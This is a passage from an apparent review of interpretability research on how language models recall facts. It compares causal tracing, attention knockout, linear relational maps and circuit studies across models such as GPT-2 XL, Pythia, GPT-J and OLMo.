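The heuristics group uses invented names because the model cannot have memorised anything about people who don't exist. GPT-2 XL completes "Balo Windhair has a citizenship of" with "Canada". This is prompt bias, since the model gives much the same answer without the name.

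The groups differ in correctness as well as in where the answer comes from. Exact recall contains only correct answers, invented people have no correct answer, and guesses can be wrong, as with Sonar Kollektiv, which is from Berlin. The filters in the original tracings would have excluded both wrong guesses and invented people. PRISM's heuristics and guesswork groups are therefore stand-ins for the lucky answers in CounterFact rather than samples of them.

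The exact recall group's 1,322 prompts for GPT-2 XL cover only 191 facts, each in about seven wordings. The model may answer some of these prompts without recalling the fact. For example, it could guess "Japan" for "Shibuya-kei, that was created in" from the name alone, since Shibuya is a district of Tokyo. Saynova and colleagues acknowledge that their name filter works only for people.

### Shortcuts in CounterFact

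They applied the same checks to the 1,209 CounterFact prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. In 510 of them, they found a possible shortcut: prompt bias in 335, name bias in 155 and both in 20. They also found that 365 had subjects too unpopular for the model to have been likely to memorise the fact. These two groups overlap:

| Popularity score | Shortcut found | No shortcut found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
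| Below 1,000 | 172 | 193 | 365 |
| Above 1,000 | 338 | 478 | 816 |
| Total | 510 | 671 | 1,181 |

Of the prompts, 703 (58%) show at least one sign that the model may not have recalled the fact, and 478 show none. The remaining 28 appear to have no popularity score.

The number of recalled facts could be higher than 478, because a model doesn't necessarily use a shortcut that is available. It can memorise the birthplace of someone whose name also gives it away. The name filter flagged 175 of the 205 prompts it could check, or 85% (the paper gives 92.5%, which doesn't match its own counts). A filter that flags so many prompts can't do much to separate recall from guessing. The number could also be lower, because CounterFact doesn't have enough wordings per fact for the confidence test, so some of the 478 may be lucky guesses.

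A smaller set of prompts clearly reveals the answer. In some, GPT-2 XL itself added the revealing words, as in "[name] professionally plays the sport of ice", where "hockey" follows whoever the player is. In 22 prompts, adding noise to the subject made the answer more likely, and in another 37 it lowered the answer's probability by less than 40%. Eight prompts contain "not". For example, the dataset counts "French" as the correct completion of "The language used by Louis Bonaparte is not the language of the".

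### Causal tracing of each group

Saynova and colleagues ran causal tracing on 1,000 prompts from each group, using the original settings. They measured each effect as a share of the probability lost to the noise, so that confident answers would not count for more than unconfident ones.

Only exact recall showed the clear peak that Meng and colleagues had reported, in the middle MLP layers at the last subject token. In ordinary text, those layers had no special role, and the largest effects came from late layers at the last token of the prompt. Guesswork also depended on late layers at the last token. For the heuristics group, no single location was decisive, although the last subject token mattered more than it did in ordinary text. Results from the two Llama 2 models led to the same conclusions.

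This supports the original interpretation of the peak for the facts GPT-2 XL most probably memorised. If the peak only reflected the grammar of a sentence that starts with a name, it should also have appeared in ordinary text, because the Wikipedia sentences start with the subject too.

The researchers then mixed 330 exact recall prompts, 340 heuristics prompts and 330 guesses. The average over this mixture again peaked at the last subject token, although 67% of the prompts came from groups that don't show the peak clearly. The researchers don't claim that the published result came from a mixture like this one. Tracing the 478 CounterFact prompts without warning signs separately from the 510 with a possible shortcut would test this more directly, but they don't report doing so.

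The model's confidence may explain part of the difference between the groups. The main results use the answers the model gave the highest probabilities within each group. With low-probability answers, the last token of the prompt mattered more. Saynova and colleagues acknowledge that models may work differently when they are unsure, whatever the source of the answer.

The groups' average results are also easier to tell apart than the results for single prompts. The researchers trained a small neural network to identify a prompt's group from its tracing results. For GPT-2 XL, its accuracy was 73%, compared with 25% by chance. It recognised 91% of the ordinary text but only 72% of exact recall and 55% of guesswork. When it mislabelled exact recall, it usually labelled it as heuristics. A single prompt's trace therefore doesn't reliably show whether the model remembered a fact.

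### How a minority can shape the average

Suppose, as an invented example, that a researcher traces 100 prompts, of which 33 are recalled facts and 67 are something else. The model assigns much higher probability to its answers for the recalled facts, so the noise lowers the probability of each of those answers by 50 percentage points and each of the others by only 5.

| Restored at | Recalled facts (33) | Other prompts (67) | Average (100) |
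|---|---|---|---|
| Last subject token | 20 points | 0.5 points | 6.9 points |
| Last token of the prompt | 5 points | 1.5 points | 2.7 points |

For two-thirds of the prompts, the last token of the prompt matters three times as much as the last subject token. The last subject token still appears to matter most in the average over all prompts, because recalled facts dominate that average when their answers have more probability to lose and recover.

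Dividing by the loss gives every prompt equal weight. The last subject token now recovers 40% of the loss for recalled facts and 10% for the others, which averages 19.9% across all prompts. The last token of the prompt recovers 10% for recalled facts and 30% for the others, which averages 23.4%, so the ranking of the two tokens reverses.

In the real mixture, normalising weakened the peak at the last subject token but didn't remove it. The heuristics prompts have no strong peak of their own, so one group with a sharp peak can determine the shape of the average even with equal weights. Researchers therefore also need to look at the groups separately or at the spread across prompts.

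### Attention knockout of each group

Saynova and colleagues also repeated Geva and colleagues' attention knockout in GPT-2 XL, again blocking nine layers at a time. The table shows roughly how much the answer's probability fell when the last token could not attend to the subject or to the other words.

| Prompts | Subject blocked | Other words blocked |
|---|---|---|
| CounterFact, from Geva and colleagues | 60% | 35–45% |
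| Exact recall | 80% | 15% |
| Guesswork | 40% | 50% |
| Heuristics | Little or no fall | 20% |
| Ordinary text | 7% | 50% |

(For exact recall with the other words blocked, the paper gives "15% to 45%", which seems to mean a fall of 15% compared with 45% in the original study.)

The result supports the final step of the original account, in which the last token reads the answer from the subject's vector in the middle to upper layers. The effect is larger for exact recall than for CounterFact, as expected if CounterFact also contains guesses. Attention to the first token inflated the original figure, and the subject includes that token here too. However, blocking attention to the first token doesn't by itself cause a large fall, because the subject also includes it in ordinary text, where blocking attention to the subject hardly matters.

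The results give much less support to the early step, in which information about the relation travels to the last token. Blocking the other words had the largest effect on guesses and ordinary text, and Saynova and colleagues suggest that the original figures averaged exact recall and guesses together.

The choice of relations could also explain this. PRISM has seven, and the answer is a place for all of them except a person's field of work. If a model strongly associates Thomas Ong with Singapore, it may answer "Singapore" to almost any question about a place, so losing the relation would have little effect on its answers. This might not hold for subjects with several well-known attributes of different types, such as an athlete's sport, team and nationality.

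The heuristics result is puzzling, because a guess based on a name has to use the name. Blocking the subject slightly lowered the probability of answers with name bias and clearly raised it for those with prompt bias, so the two effects partly cancel in the average. But the effect for name bias is surprisingly small even on its own. Information about the name's apparent nationality may move to the words after it in early layers, and from there to the last token. Saynova and colleagues leave the small effects to further study.

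In the test of which component extracts the answer, attention succeeded more often for exact recall than it had for CounterFact. In ordinary text, late MLPs at the last token did most of the extraction. Extraction rates for guesses were low, partly because PRISM accepts any of the model's top three answers, while the test counts an extraction only if the answer scores highest. In "Joseph Clay was originally from", for example, the traced guess, "Ohio", is the model's second choice.

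### Variation among recalled facts

Even when every example is a recalled fact, the average can mislead if the model processes the facts in different layers. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for tracing and editing facts, reports that causal tracing located "Paris" in layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", in layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" and in layer 20 for "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in". This is only one fact in three wordings, and small differences between neighbouring layers can change the top layer in a single trace. Still, it's a good reason not to treat the peak of an average as the location of any particular fact.

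Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, traced facts one at a time in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. Instead of asking which layer restores the answer, they looked for the smallest set of layers that has to process the subject. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", the method works as follows:

1. The researchers copy the vector for "Angela Merkel" at one layer into all later layers, so that no further processing of the name takes place. They look for the earliest layer at which the model still answers "German", which in their illustration is layer 9.
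2. They feed the name's input vector directly into a later layer, skipping those in between. The skipped layers receive values from the same prompt about Bill Gates, whose answer is "English". A jump to layer 5 fails, but a jump to layer 4 still gives "German".
3. They repeat the search from the output of layer 4 and find that the next jump can go as far as layer 8. They continue until the subject's vector is sufficient for the answer.

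For most facts, the model needed several layers, often with gaps between them, and processing ended in the early to middle layers. The earlier tracings found roughly the same location. But a smooth band of important layers in their averaged results may come from many facts that each use a few separate layers within the band.

Most facts also had at least one alternative set of layers, usually longer and deeper, that was enough to produce the right answer. Hochman and colleagues see these as backups. The evidence is indirect, because skipping layers gives the later ones inputs they would never normally receive. The experiment shows that the alternative layers can produce the answer, but it doesn't show that the model uses them when no layers are skipped. The prompts are still short statements with one-word answers.

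Circuit searches have a similar problem with averages. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* deliberately mixed two tasks and found that existing methods returned one circuit for both. It then divided single tasks into variants, using 600 prompts to find each variant's circuit and 200 to test it. A circuit found on one variant also explained the model's behaviour on another in fewer than half of the comparisons.

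If a circuit fails on another circuit's prompts, that is harder to dismiss as search noise than a difference in structure between the two. When Makou and colleagues extended their word-frequency test to subject–verb agreement, the circuits again differed in structure but still worked on each other's prompts.

### Facts inside longer text

PRISM's ordinary text is the only natural text in these tracings, and Saynova and colleagues chose it so that it would not require a fact. They cut Wikipedia sentences to at most ten words and dropped any where the word after the cut began with a capital letter or a number. This excludes naturally written statements of fact such as "Doyle won a gold medal in 1805". The fact prompts all come from templates, and nearly all of these begin with the subject. PRISM therefore shows how GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 recall facts in templates and how they continue natural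 sentences without facts, but not how they recall a fact within a natural passage.

Even recent tracings of fact recall often use only one prompt format. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) studies facts that change over time, using prompts that specify a year, in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. One of the two routes it describes carries the year through the subject's vector, which is possible only if the year comes before the subject. The paper restricts its claims to its one English prompt format. Moving the year after the subject while keeping the answer last would produce a different construction or an unusual sentence, so a change in the route might only be a reaction to odd English. Separating the effect of word order from the effect of odd wording would require a language in which both orders are natural.

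Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, asked models for the same facts in short and long answers. They used a language model to help write five questions about each of 600 Wikipedia topics, and asked each question both alone and as part of one long question that combined all five. Across 16 models, accuracy in the long answers fell from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth. A model that answers a short prompt correctly may therefore fail to retrieve the same fact while writing something longer.

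To test whether the same components produced the short and long answers, the researchers studied 60 facts in each of four Qwen models with roughly 1 to 4 billion parameters. The model got half of these facts right in both forms and the other half right in only one. They set the output of each attention head and MLP layer to zero, ranked the components by how much this lowered the logit of each answer token, and kept the smallest set from the top of the ranking that recovered at least 90% of the logit. They then measured the overlap between the sets for the short and long answers by dividing the number of components in both sets by the number in either.

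The overlap was 0.316 for facts the model answered correctly in both forms and 0.272 for the others. The difference is statistically reliable but small, and it may partly reflect that right and wrong answers usually contain different words. The 0.316 figure is more relevant to templates, and it looks low for the same fact answered correctly twice. But the study gives no baseline, such as the overlap between two short wordings of one question, so we can't tell how much of the change comes from the longer answer.

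The method also adds uncertainty. Adding a constant to every logit leaves a model's probabilities unchanged, so 90% of a single logit has no fixed meaning. This is one reason other researchers use logit differences. Setting components to zero can also do damage unrelated to the fact. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues say they chose zeroing because contrasting prompts are hard to construct for long answers.

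*Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (Popovič and Färber, 2026) came closer to natural text by using FewRel, a collection of Wikipedia sentences in which annotators marked two entities and the relation between them. A sentence may reveal the relation only after the second entity, and a model that processes text from left to right doesn't have those later words when it predicts that entity. The researchers therefore gave the model the whole sentence with both entities blanked out, as in "She is the wife of Bollywood actor, [_] and mother of [_] and Krishna Shroff". They then examined the attention heads at the point in the completed sentence where "Tiger Shroff" should come next.

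A linear classifier trained on five examples of each of five relations used the output of individual heads to identify the relation in new sentences. It was correct 90% to 91% of the time in three Llama 3 models and 90% in Qwen3 4B, compared with 20% for guessing. When the classifier could use only what the heads had copied from the last token of the subject, accuracy fell to about 65% in all four models. In these sentences, most of the readable information about the relation seems to reach the last position from other words. This fits the role that Geva and colleagues gave to the relation, although PRISM found that role to be weak for exact recall.

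The two results don't contradict each other, because the classifier can detect information that the model's answer doesn't depend on. Knockout tests that dependence, but Popovič and Färber didn't intervene on the model. The classifier can also identify the relation without the model recalling anything, because the words "mother of" are enough to mark it as parent and child, whether or not the model has stored the name of Jackie Shroff's son.

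## From one relation to many: athletes' sports, linear decoding and lists of cities

Tracings based on CounterFact average over dozens of relations, so they can't show whether a model recalls a person's sport in the same way as a company's headquarters. In *Fact Finding* (2023), Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind traced just one relation in detail, the sport an athlete plays.

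The researchers wanted to find out how a model stores facts in superposition, spreading many facts over the same neurons. They expected superposition especially for facts about people, because a single piece of a name usually isn't enough to identify someone and the model has to combine the pieces before it can look anything up. Athletes also provide many examples of each answer. The researchers argue that understanding one narrow case deeply is often more useful than insisting on generality, and they only conjecture that models recall other kinds of facts in similar ways.

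### Three sports in Pythia-2.8b

Each prompt starts with "Fact: Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf", followed by the same kind of sentence about another athlete, cut off before the sport. The researchers used 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football. They started with several thousand and kept those for whom Pythia-2.8b gave the correct sport a probability above 50%, to reduce the number of lucky guesses.

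They describe three steps:

1. In the first two layers, attention brings the parts of the name together at its last token.
2. The MLPs in the next five layers turn the combined name into a vector from which a linear classifier can read the sport.
3. Attention heads at the end of the prompt, mainly head 16.20, copy the sport from the name.

To test this account, they replaced parts of the model with simpler ones and measured how often the modified model still picked the right sport, which guessing would do a third of the time. Their linear readout needs no training because its weights come from head 16.20 and the matrix that converts vectors into word scores.

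| What remains of the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Everything, after filtering | 100% |
| Linear readout from the name at layer 16 | 98% |
| Linear readout from the name at layer 6 | about 90% |
| Name without the rest of the prompt, no attention from layer 2 onwards, readout at layer 6 | 85% |
| The same, with a readout at layer 15 | 94% |

So the model looks up the sport when it processes the name, even if nothing in the prompt mentions sports. The lookup is therefore less likely to depend on the template, although the researchers didn't test names in natural text.

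The researchers didn't explain how the second step works. They treat the five MLP layers as a single block and know roughly what goes in and what comes out, but not how the neurons turn "Tim" and "Duncan" into "basketball", which was the original question about superposition.

The third step also varies within the relation. Head 19.24 is consistently important only for baseball players, and head 22.17 only for basketball players and some baseball players. A circuit found using only basketball players would therefore have included somewhat different heads.

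### A linear map for each relation

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, asked a similar question about the last step for 47 relations. To complete "Miles Davis plays the", the model passes the vector at "Davis" through many nonlinear layers before it predicts "trumpet". Hernandez and colleagues tested whether one affine map, a matrix plus a constant, can replace all of that:

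F(s) ≈ βWs + b

Here s is the subject's vector in an early or middle layer, and F(s) is the final vector, from which the model predicts the next word. Each relation has its own W and b, which the researchers estimate from eight examples:

1. They write a prompt for each subject, preceded by the other seven examples with their answers.
2. At each subject they calculate the Jacobian J, a table of how much each number in the output changes when each number in the subject's vector changes slightly.
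3. W is the average of the eight Jacobians, and b is the average of F(s) − Js.

If the vectors were single numbers, with an output of 7 at s = 2 and a slope of 3, the approximation would be 7 + 3(s − 2), or 3s + 1, so W would be 3 and b would be 1. In practice the slope is too shallow. In the four relations they checked, the real change between two subjects averaged 2.5 to 4.3 times the estimate. They therefore multiply W by a constant β, which is 2.25 for GPT-J.

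They evaluate the map in two ways. Faithfulness is the percentage of new subjects for which the map and the model give the same top answer. Causality tests whether the map can be used in reverse. To make the model say that Miles Davis plays the guitar, the researchers add W⁻¹(o′ − o) to his vector, where o and o′ are the final vectors for "trumpet" and "guitar", and check whether "guitar" becomes the model's top answer. (They use an approximate inverse that ignores the weakest directions of W.)

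The relations cover more than 10,000 facts. GPT-J completed about half of them correctly, and the researchers evaluated only that half. Faithfulness in GPT-J ranged from 6% for a company's CEO to 98% for the comparative form of an adjective, and it was above 60% for almost half of the relations.

*Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) repeated the measurement for 28 relations in OLMo-3-7B. The table shows some of the relations in both studies.

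| Relation | Possible answers | GPT-J, faithfulness | GPT-J, causality | OLMo-3-7B, faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country's largest city | 24 | 92% | 99% | 92% |
| Country's capital | 24 | 88% | 99% | 88% |
| Athlete's sport | 5 | 76% | 94% | 95% |
| Musician's instrument | 6 | 59% | 76% | 89% |
| Country's currency | 23 | 58% | 98% | 40% |
| Athlete's position | 14 | 42% | 74% | 61% |
| Star's constellation | 31 | 41% | 27% | 47% |
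| Landmark's country | 91 | 36% | 68% | 80% |
| Company's headquarters | 163 | 21% | 49% | 54% |
| Person's father | 968 | 7% | 28% | 7% |
| Company's CEO | 287 | 6% | 31% | 5% |

Rohweder and colleagues tuned β separately for each relation, using the same subjects they scored, while Hernandez and colleagues used one β for the whole model. The higher scores in OLMo-3 therefore don't show that it is more linear than GPT-J.

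A model can recall facts correctly even when a linear map approximates the relation poorly. GPT-J correctly named the CEOs of 69 companies, but no linear method that Hernandez and colleagues tried exceeded 6% faithfulness on that relation. They suspect that the model cannot encode so many possible names linearly in a single layer and uses a more complicated procedure.

Rewording the prompt made much less difference than changing the relation. Faithfulness in GPT-J was 78% to 81% across three wordings of the question about sport, 84% to 87% across four wordings for capitals, and 41% to 46% across three for occupations. This check covered only four relations, and all the wordings were short templates. Rohweder and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Valer and colleagues that found linearity does vary with the phrasing of a relation.

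Google DeepMind's 98% and GPT-J's 76% for sport are hard to compare, because the DeepMind readout chooses among only three sports, while the GPT-J map must rank the model's answer above every other word in the vocabulary. Both results suggest that a model can get from a name to a sport by a roughly linear step, but the larger study shows that this is unusual. Sport ranks fourth among the 26 factual relations in GPT-J, behind three relations about countries, and the median is about 50%. The DeepMind team chose sport for other reasons, but it is one of the easiest relations to read linearly.

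### Training frequency and what a name evokes

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, looked in the training data for the cause of these differences. They studied about two dozen of the factual relations in GPT-J and in two OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, whose training data is public. They searched about 2 trillion tokens of the OLMo data for training sequences that contain both a subject and its answer, such as "John Lennon" and "The Beatles".

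The average number of such co-occurrences correlated more strongly with a relation's causality score (0.82) than the frequency of the subject alone (0.66) or the answer alone (0.59) did. Average causality exceeded 90% once a relation's subjects and answers had occurred together about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in OLMo-1B. The researchers also tested versions of the OLMo models saved at eight points in training, and relations that had reached the threshold early already had good maps.

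The link between frequency and linearity partly carried over between models. Merullo and colleagues trained a statistical model to estimate, from OLMo's map scores and answer probabilities, how often an answer appears in the training data. Its estimates for GPT-J were within a factor of ten of the true count 65% of the time, compared with 42% without the map scores and 31% for always guessing the average. When they trained on GPT-J and tested on OLMo, the figure was only 49%, compared with 41% for either alternative.

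In one exception, OLMo-7B named the constellation of 84% of stars correctly when given solved examples, but causality was only 44%. The stars and constellations had occurred together only about 21 times on average. This low frequency may explain why the map is poor, but not how the model recalls these facts. The study is also correlational, so it can't show that adding more examples to the training data would make a relation linear.

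Rohweder and colleagues found a weaker link in OLMo-3-7B, where co-occurrence had a rank correlation of 0.46 with faithfulness. They measured faithfulness instead of causality, used a different set of relations, and counted whole documents instead of training sequences, so this isn't a failed replication. But it means the figure of 0.82 may depend a good deal on how one measures success.

Their own explanation is that a relation is linear when the model readily associates the answer with the subject. To test this, they gave the model prompts that don't mention the relation, such as "Russia is known for", and used Jacobians, averaged over other subjects of the same type, to convert the subject's vector into a ranking of words. They scored each relation by how high the model's answer to the actual question ranked. Across the 28 relations, this score had a correlation of 0.74 with faithfulness.

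In six other models, the correlation was between 0.43 (GPT-J) and 0.69 (Gemma 2 9B). These figures depend partly on the neutral prompt. In Qwen3 8B, the original wording gave 0.34, and seven alternatives gave between 0.24 and 0.73. After seeing unusually large vectors at the first token, the researchers added a line break before the subject for four of the models, which raised the correlation in Qwen3 8B to 0.66. In that model and in GPT-J, converting the subject's vector directly into word scores predicted success better than their method. This conversion doesn't use the relation either, so the result supports the same explanation.

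The number of possible answers explains some of the exceptions. A landmark's continent scored 92%, although continents rank low among the words that landmarks evoke. Merullo and colleagues had dropped this relation because 74% of the answers in the dataset are "Antarctica", so a map could score well without learning much about the landmarks. Parents and CEOs, where nearly every subject has a different answer, scored lower than expected from the subjects' vectors.

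The scores can also be wrong because both studies compare only the first token of an answer. Asked which university a person attended, OLMo-3 answered just "University" for 54 of 91 people, so a map that always predicts that word would appear fairly successful. Two relations about years initially scored 100% because the first token was a blank space. Leaving that error in would have reduced the main correlation from 0.74 to 0.42, so a result based on 28 relations can depend heavily on two of them.

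### Several components adding up to one answer

A linear map describes the overall effect of the later layers but doesn't show which components produce it. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, studied those components, mainly in Pythia-2.8b, the same model as in *Fact Finding*. They wrote a small dataset of prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". They calculated how much each attention head at the last token directly adds to the logit of each possible answer, and how much of that comes from the subject and from the relation.

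They found four kinds of contribution:

- Subject heads read the name and raise facts about it, such as "Italy" and "Rome".
- Relation heads read the words after the name and raise many answers of the right type, such as "Italy" and "Spain".
- Mixed heads do both.
- MLPs at the last token also raise many answers of the right type, without favouring the correct one.

The correct answer wins because it is the only one that all of them raise. Some invented numbers show how this works:

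| Contribution | Italy | Rome | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the subject | +3 | +3 | 0 |
| From the relation | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| Total | +5 | +3 | +2 |

This changes the three-step account of recall, in which attention uses the relation to select the right fact about the subject. Subject heads raise the scores of the same facts whatever the relation is. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them still raises the score of "basketball", though the relation can affect how strongly such a head attends to the name.

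The relation raises the scores of both "Italy" and "Spain" by 2, so comparing these two answers misses its contribution. Google DeepMind's researchers compared one sport with another, so they found the heads that choose the sport but not those that make the model answer with a sport at all. They suspected this, and suggested that the golf example in their prompt raises the scores of all sports. Nanda worked on both studies.

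The two studies agree on at least one component, head 22.17. Chughtai and colleagues found that it raises "basketball" but no other sport, and the DeepMind team found it most consistently important for basketball players. Other heads work across relations. Head 13.31 is a relation head for both sports and countries, and head 17.2 raises several related facts about a country, including its currency and cities. Someone who knew the circuit for sports would therefore know some of the heads for countries, but probably not the subject heads, which tend to handle one kind of attribute.

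Chughtai and colleagues briefly checked GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and other sizes of Pythia and reported similar mechanisms. Preliminary results suggest that the output of relation heads depends more on the subject in larger models, so subject and relation may be less cleanly separated there. Their method measures only what a component adds directly to the answer. They warn that splitting this contribution by token may mislead in longer texts, where a model can store information at the words in between. The division into subject and relation may therefore partly reflect the short prompts.

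### Questions with several answers

A question about a country's cities, unlike one about its capital, has many correct answers. Yan and Jia (2025), in *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, studied such questions in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. They asked each model to list three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three movies with an actor, and kept only the lists in which all three answers were correct.

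| Question | Subjects | Kept, Llama 3 | Kept, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities in a country | 168 | 122 (72.6%) | 116 (69.0%) |
| Songs by an artist | 2,077 | 261 (12.6%) | 206 (9.9%) |
| Movies with an actor | 8,790 | 1,285 (14.6%) | 965 (11.0%) |

To list a second city, a model has to recall the country's cities and avoid repeating the first. It could do this by recalling a different city each time. Yan and Jia found instead that both models raise all the answers at every step and then lower those they have already given:

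1. In the middle layers, attention copies information about the subject to the last token.
2. From the middle layers onwards, MLPs at that token raise all three answers.
3. From about layer 28, attention to earlier answers lowers their logits, and the MLPs strengthen this effect.

Earlier answers also help the model find new ones. When the researchers stopped the last token from attending to the first answer, the MLPs raised the remaining answers less. Adding noise to either the subject or the earlier answers damaged the predictions. In both cases, the largest gain in the answer's probability from restoring a single component was about 55 percentage points or more. Tracing questions with only one answer could not have revealed the role of earlier answers, because those prompts contain none.

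The pattern appears in both models and all three datasets, but one part of it depends on the relation. On average, attention to the subject slightly raises the answers themselves around layer 25. In the appendix, which reports each dataset separately, this effect is clearer for cities than for songs and movies in both models. The main results weight each dataset equally, so for Llama 3 the 122 countries count as much as the 1,285 actors. The small average effect may therefore come largely from cities.

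Yan and Jia don't explain the difference. Models may store a country's best-known cities more prominently than an actor's movies, much as Rohweder and colleagues suggest for linear relations. But the difference could also come from the measurement, which uses only the first token of each answer. "Shanghai" identifies a city, but "The" could begin thousands of titles, so an attention head could copy information about "The Devil Wears Prada" without noticeably raising the logit of "The". The filter also complicates the comparison, because it keeps about 70% of the countries but only 10% to 15% of the artists and actors, probably the most famous ones.

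Attention and MLPs also play different roles here than they do for athletes. In Pythia-2.8b, a few attention heads extract the sport directly from the athlete's name, whereas in these lists attention mostly brings the subject to the last token and the MLPs there produce the answers. The models, prompts and number of answers also differ, so the relation may not explain the difference in roles. Yan and Jia used a single template for each model and dataset, and say other templates still need testing.

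### How far one relation predicts another

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment in which Rohweder and colleagues combined parts of two maps in OLMo-3-7B. Each map has a subject term, βWs, and a constant, b. The researchers took the constant from one relation's map and the subject term from another's. For cities, they used 22 countries whose capital isn't their largest city, so that the output shows which relation the combined map computes.

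| Constant from | Subjects | Correct with own subject term | Subject term from | Correct with that term | Constant alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 22 | 12 | Largest city | 12 | 0 |
| Largest city | 22 | 12 | Capital | 8 | 0 |
| Position | 24 | 19 | Sport | 21 | 7 |
| Sport | 24 | 22 | Position | 21 | 6 |

The constant seems to determine which question is answered, while the subject terms of related relations are largely interchangeable. A subject term from a prompt about currencies worked less well, giving 6 correct capitals and 5 correct largest cities. In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) similarly found that they could greatly compress a collection of such maps with little loss of accuracy. After applying each map to the subjects of every other relation, they concluded that the maps extract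 broad properties that recur across relations, rather than each encoding a separate relation.

But this overlap doesn't guarantee similar success. Sport and position concern the same kind of people and use almost interchangeable subject terms, yet faithfulness is 34 percentage points lower for position in both GPT-J and OLMo-3. Results can also vary within a relation. The map for capitals was right for 7 of the 9 countries from the original dataset, but for only 5 of the 13 countries the researchers added, all of which appear less often in text. For Ivory Coast and Morocco, it gave "Paris".

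A relation's score in one model is a better guide to its score in another model than to the scores of other relations. Hernandez and colleagues report rank correlations of 0.85 between GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, 0.71 between GPT-J and LLaMA-13B, and 0.58 between GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-13B. For the 28 relations measured in both GPT-J and OLMo-3-7B, the published scores have a rank correlation of about 0.78, even though the methods differed. Some of that agreement may come from the shared dataset, in which relations with many possible answers are hard for any map. Grammatical relations are also consistently easy. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) again found linear maps highly effective for word forms.

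So a good linear map for athletes' sports in one model is a reasonable basis for expecting one in another model, but not for expecting one for athletes' positions or parents. There is less evidence about the earlier steps. A model may well combine the tokens of a name and look up facts in early MLPs even when no linear map can decode the answer, as the broader tracings of recall suggest. Nobody has yet repeated the detailed *Fact Finding* tests on a relation with a poor linear map, such as a company's CEO, to see whether only the last step changes.

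## Facts against a contradicting sentence, repeated on Pythia and Llama

Most fact prompts in the earlier tracings contain nothing that contradicts the fact. In practice, a prompt may include a document that contradicts what the model learned in training, either because the document is wrong or the world has changed. The model can then recall the stored fact or copy the answer from the document.

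Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, tested recall against copying with a template that states a falsehood and then repeats the start of the sentence: "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". They counted "Apple" as recall and "Google" as copying, and concluded that a few attention heads largely control which answer the model gives. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, repeated the study on cleaner data and then changed the model, the wording and the topic.

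### Heads that work against copying

Ortu and colleagues built their prompts from CounterFact, with 10,000 for GPT-2 small. The model preferred the false answer in 96% of them. To trace how this happens, they used the logit lens, which converts internal vectors into word scores, as Geva and colleagues had done. In GPT-2 small they found the following:

1. In early layers, the true answer scores highest at the subject ("iPhone"), and the false answer scores highest at its own position in the first sentence ("Google").
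2. At the last token, attention layers add more to the false answer's lead than MLPs do, and the first five layers add almost nothing.
3. Several heads, including 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 and 10.10, promote "Google". Heads 10.7 and 11.10 work against it and account for about 70% of all the opposition from attention heads.

Heads 10.7 and 11.10 also attend to "Google", but they lower its score and barely raise the score of "Apple". On this account, the model outputs the fact mainly because it suppresses the copied word.

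There is good evidence from natural text that head 10.7 does this. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied the head on OpenWebText. In "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict a second "love". Head 10.7 attends back to the first "love" and lowers that word's score, making "war" more likely. When the researchers removed everything the head does except this suppression, they kept 76.9% of its direct effect on the model's predictions. They didn't explain when the head acts or how strongly, so its influence on any particular answer may vary.

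To test that influence, Ortu and colleagues multiplied the attention that the last token pays to "Google" in heads 10.7 and 11.10 by 5. A weight of 0.4 would become 2, although a head's weights normally add up to 1. The share of true answers rose from 4% to 50%. The same change to three heads in Pythia-6.9b raised that model's share from 30% to 50%. Of the multipliers they tried (2, 5, 10 and 100), 5 worked best in both models.

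Dotsinski and colleagues call this intervention an "ablation", which is misleading because it amplifies the heads instead of removing them. When Ortu and colleagues actually ablated the two heads, the share of true answers fell from 4.13% to 0.65%. So at normal strength, the heads change the outcome in only about 3 or 4 of every 100 prompts, unless other components partly made up for their loss. Amplifying the heads can control the answer, but without amplification the model usually copies the answer given in the prompt on this template.

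### Prompts that did not meet the filter

Ortu and colleagues wrote that they kept only prompts the model completes correctly without the false sentence. Dotsinski and colleagues checked and found that 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts for GPT-2 small and 9,137 of the 10,000 for Pythia-6.9b met this condition. For nearly half of the GPT-2 prompts, the model's top prediction wasn't the fact even when nothing contradicted it, so those prompts can't be evidence that copying the false answer overrides a recalled fact.

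They pooled the two sets and filtered them again for each model. They also dropped prompts for which the model gave neither the true nor the false answer after the "Redefine" sentence. This left 13,120 prompts for Llama 3.1 8B, 10,697 for Pythia-6.9b and 6,098 for GPT-2 small.

The faulty filter seems to have had little effect on the main result. On the new prompts, GPT-2 small gave the true answer 5% of the time, and 46% of the time with the two heads amplified. The original study found 4% and 50%.

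### From GPT-2 to Pythia and Llama

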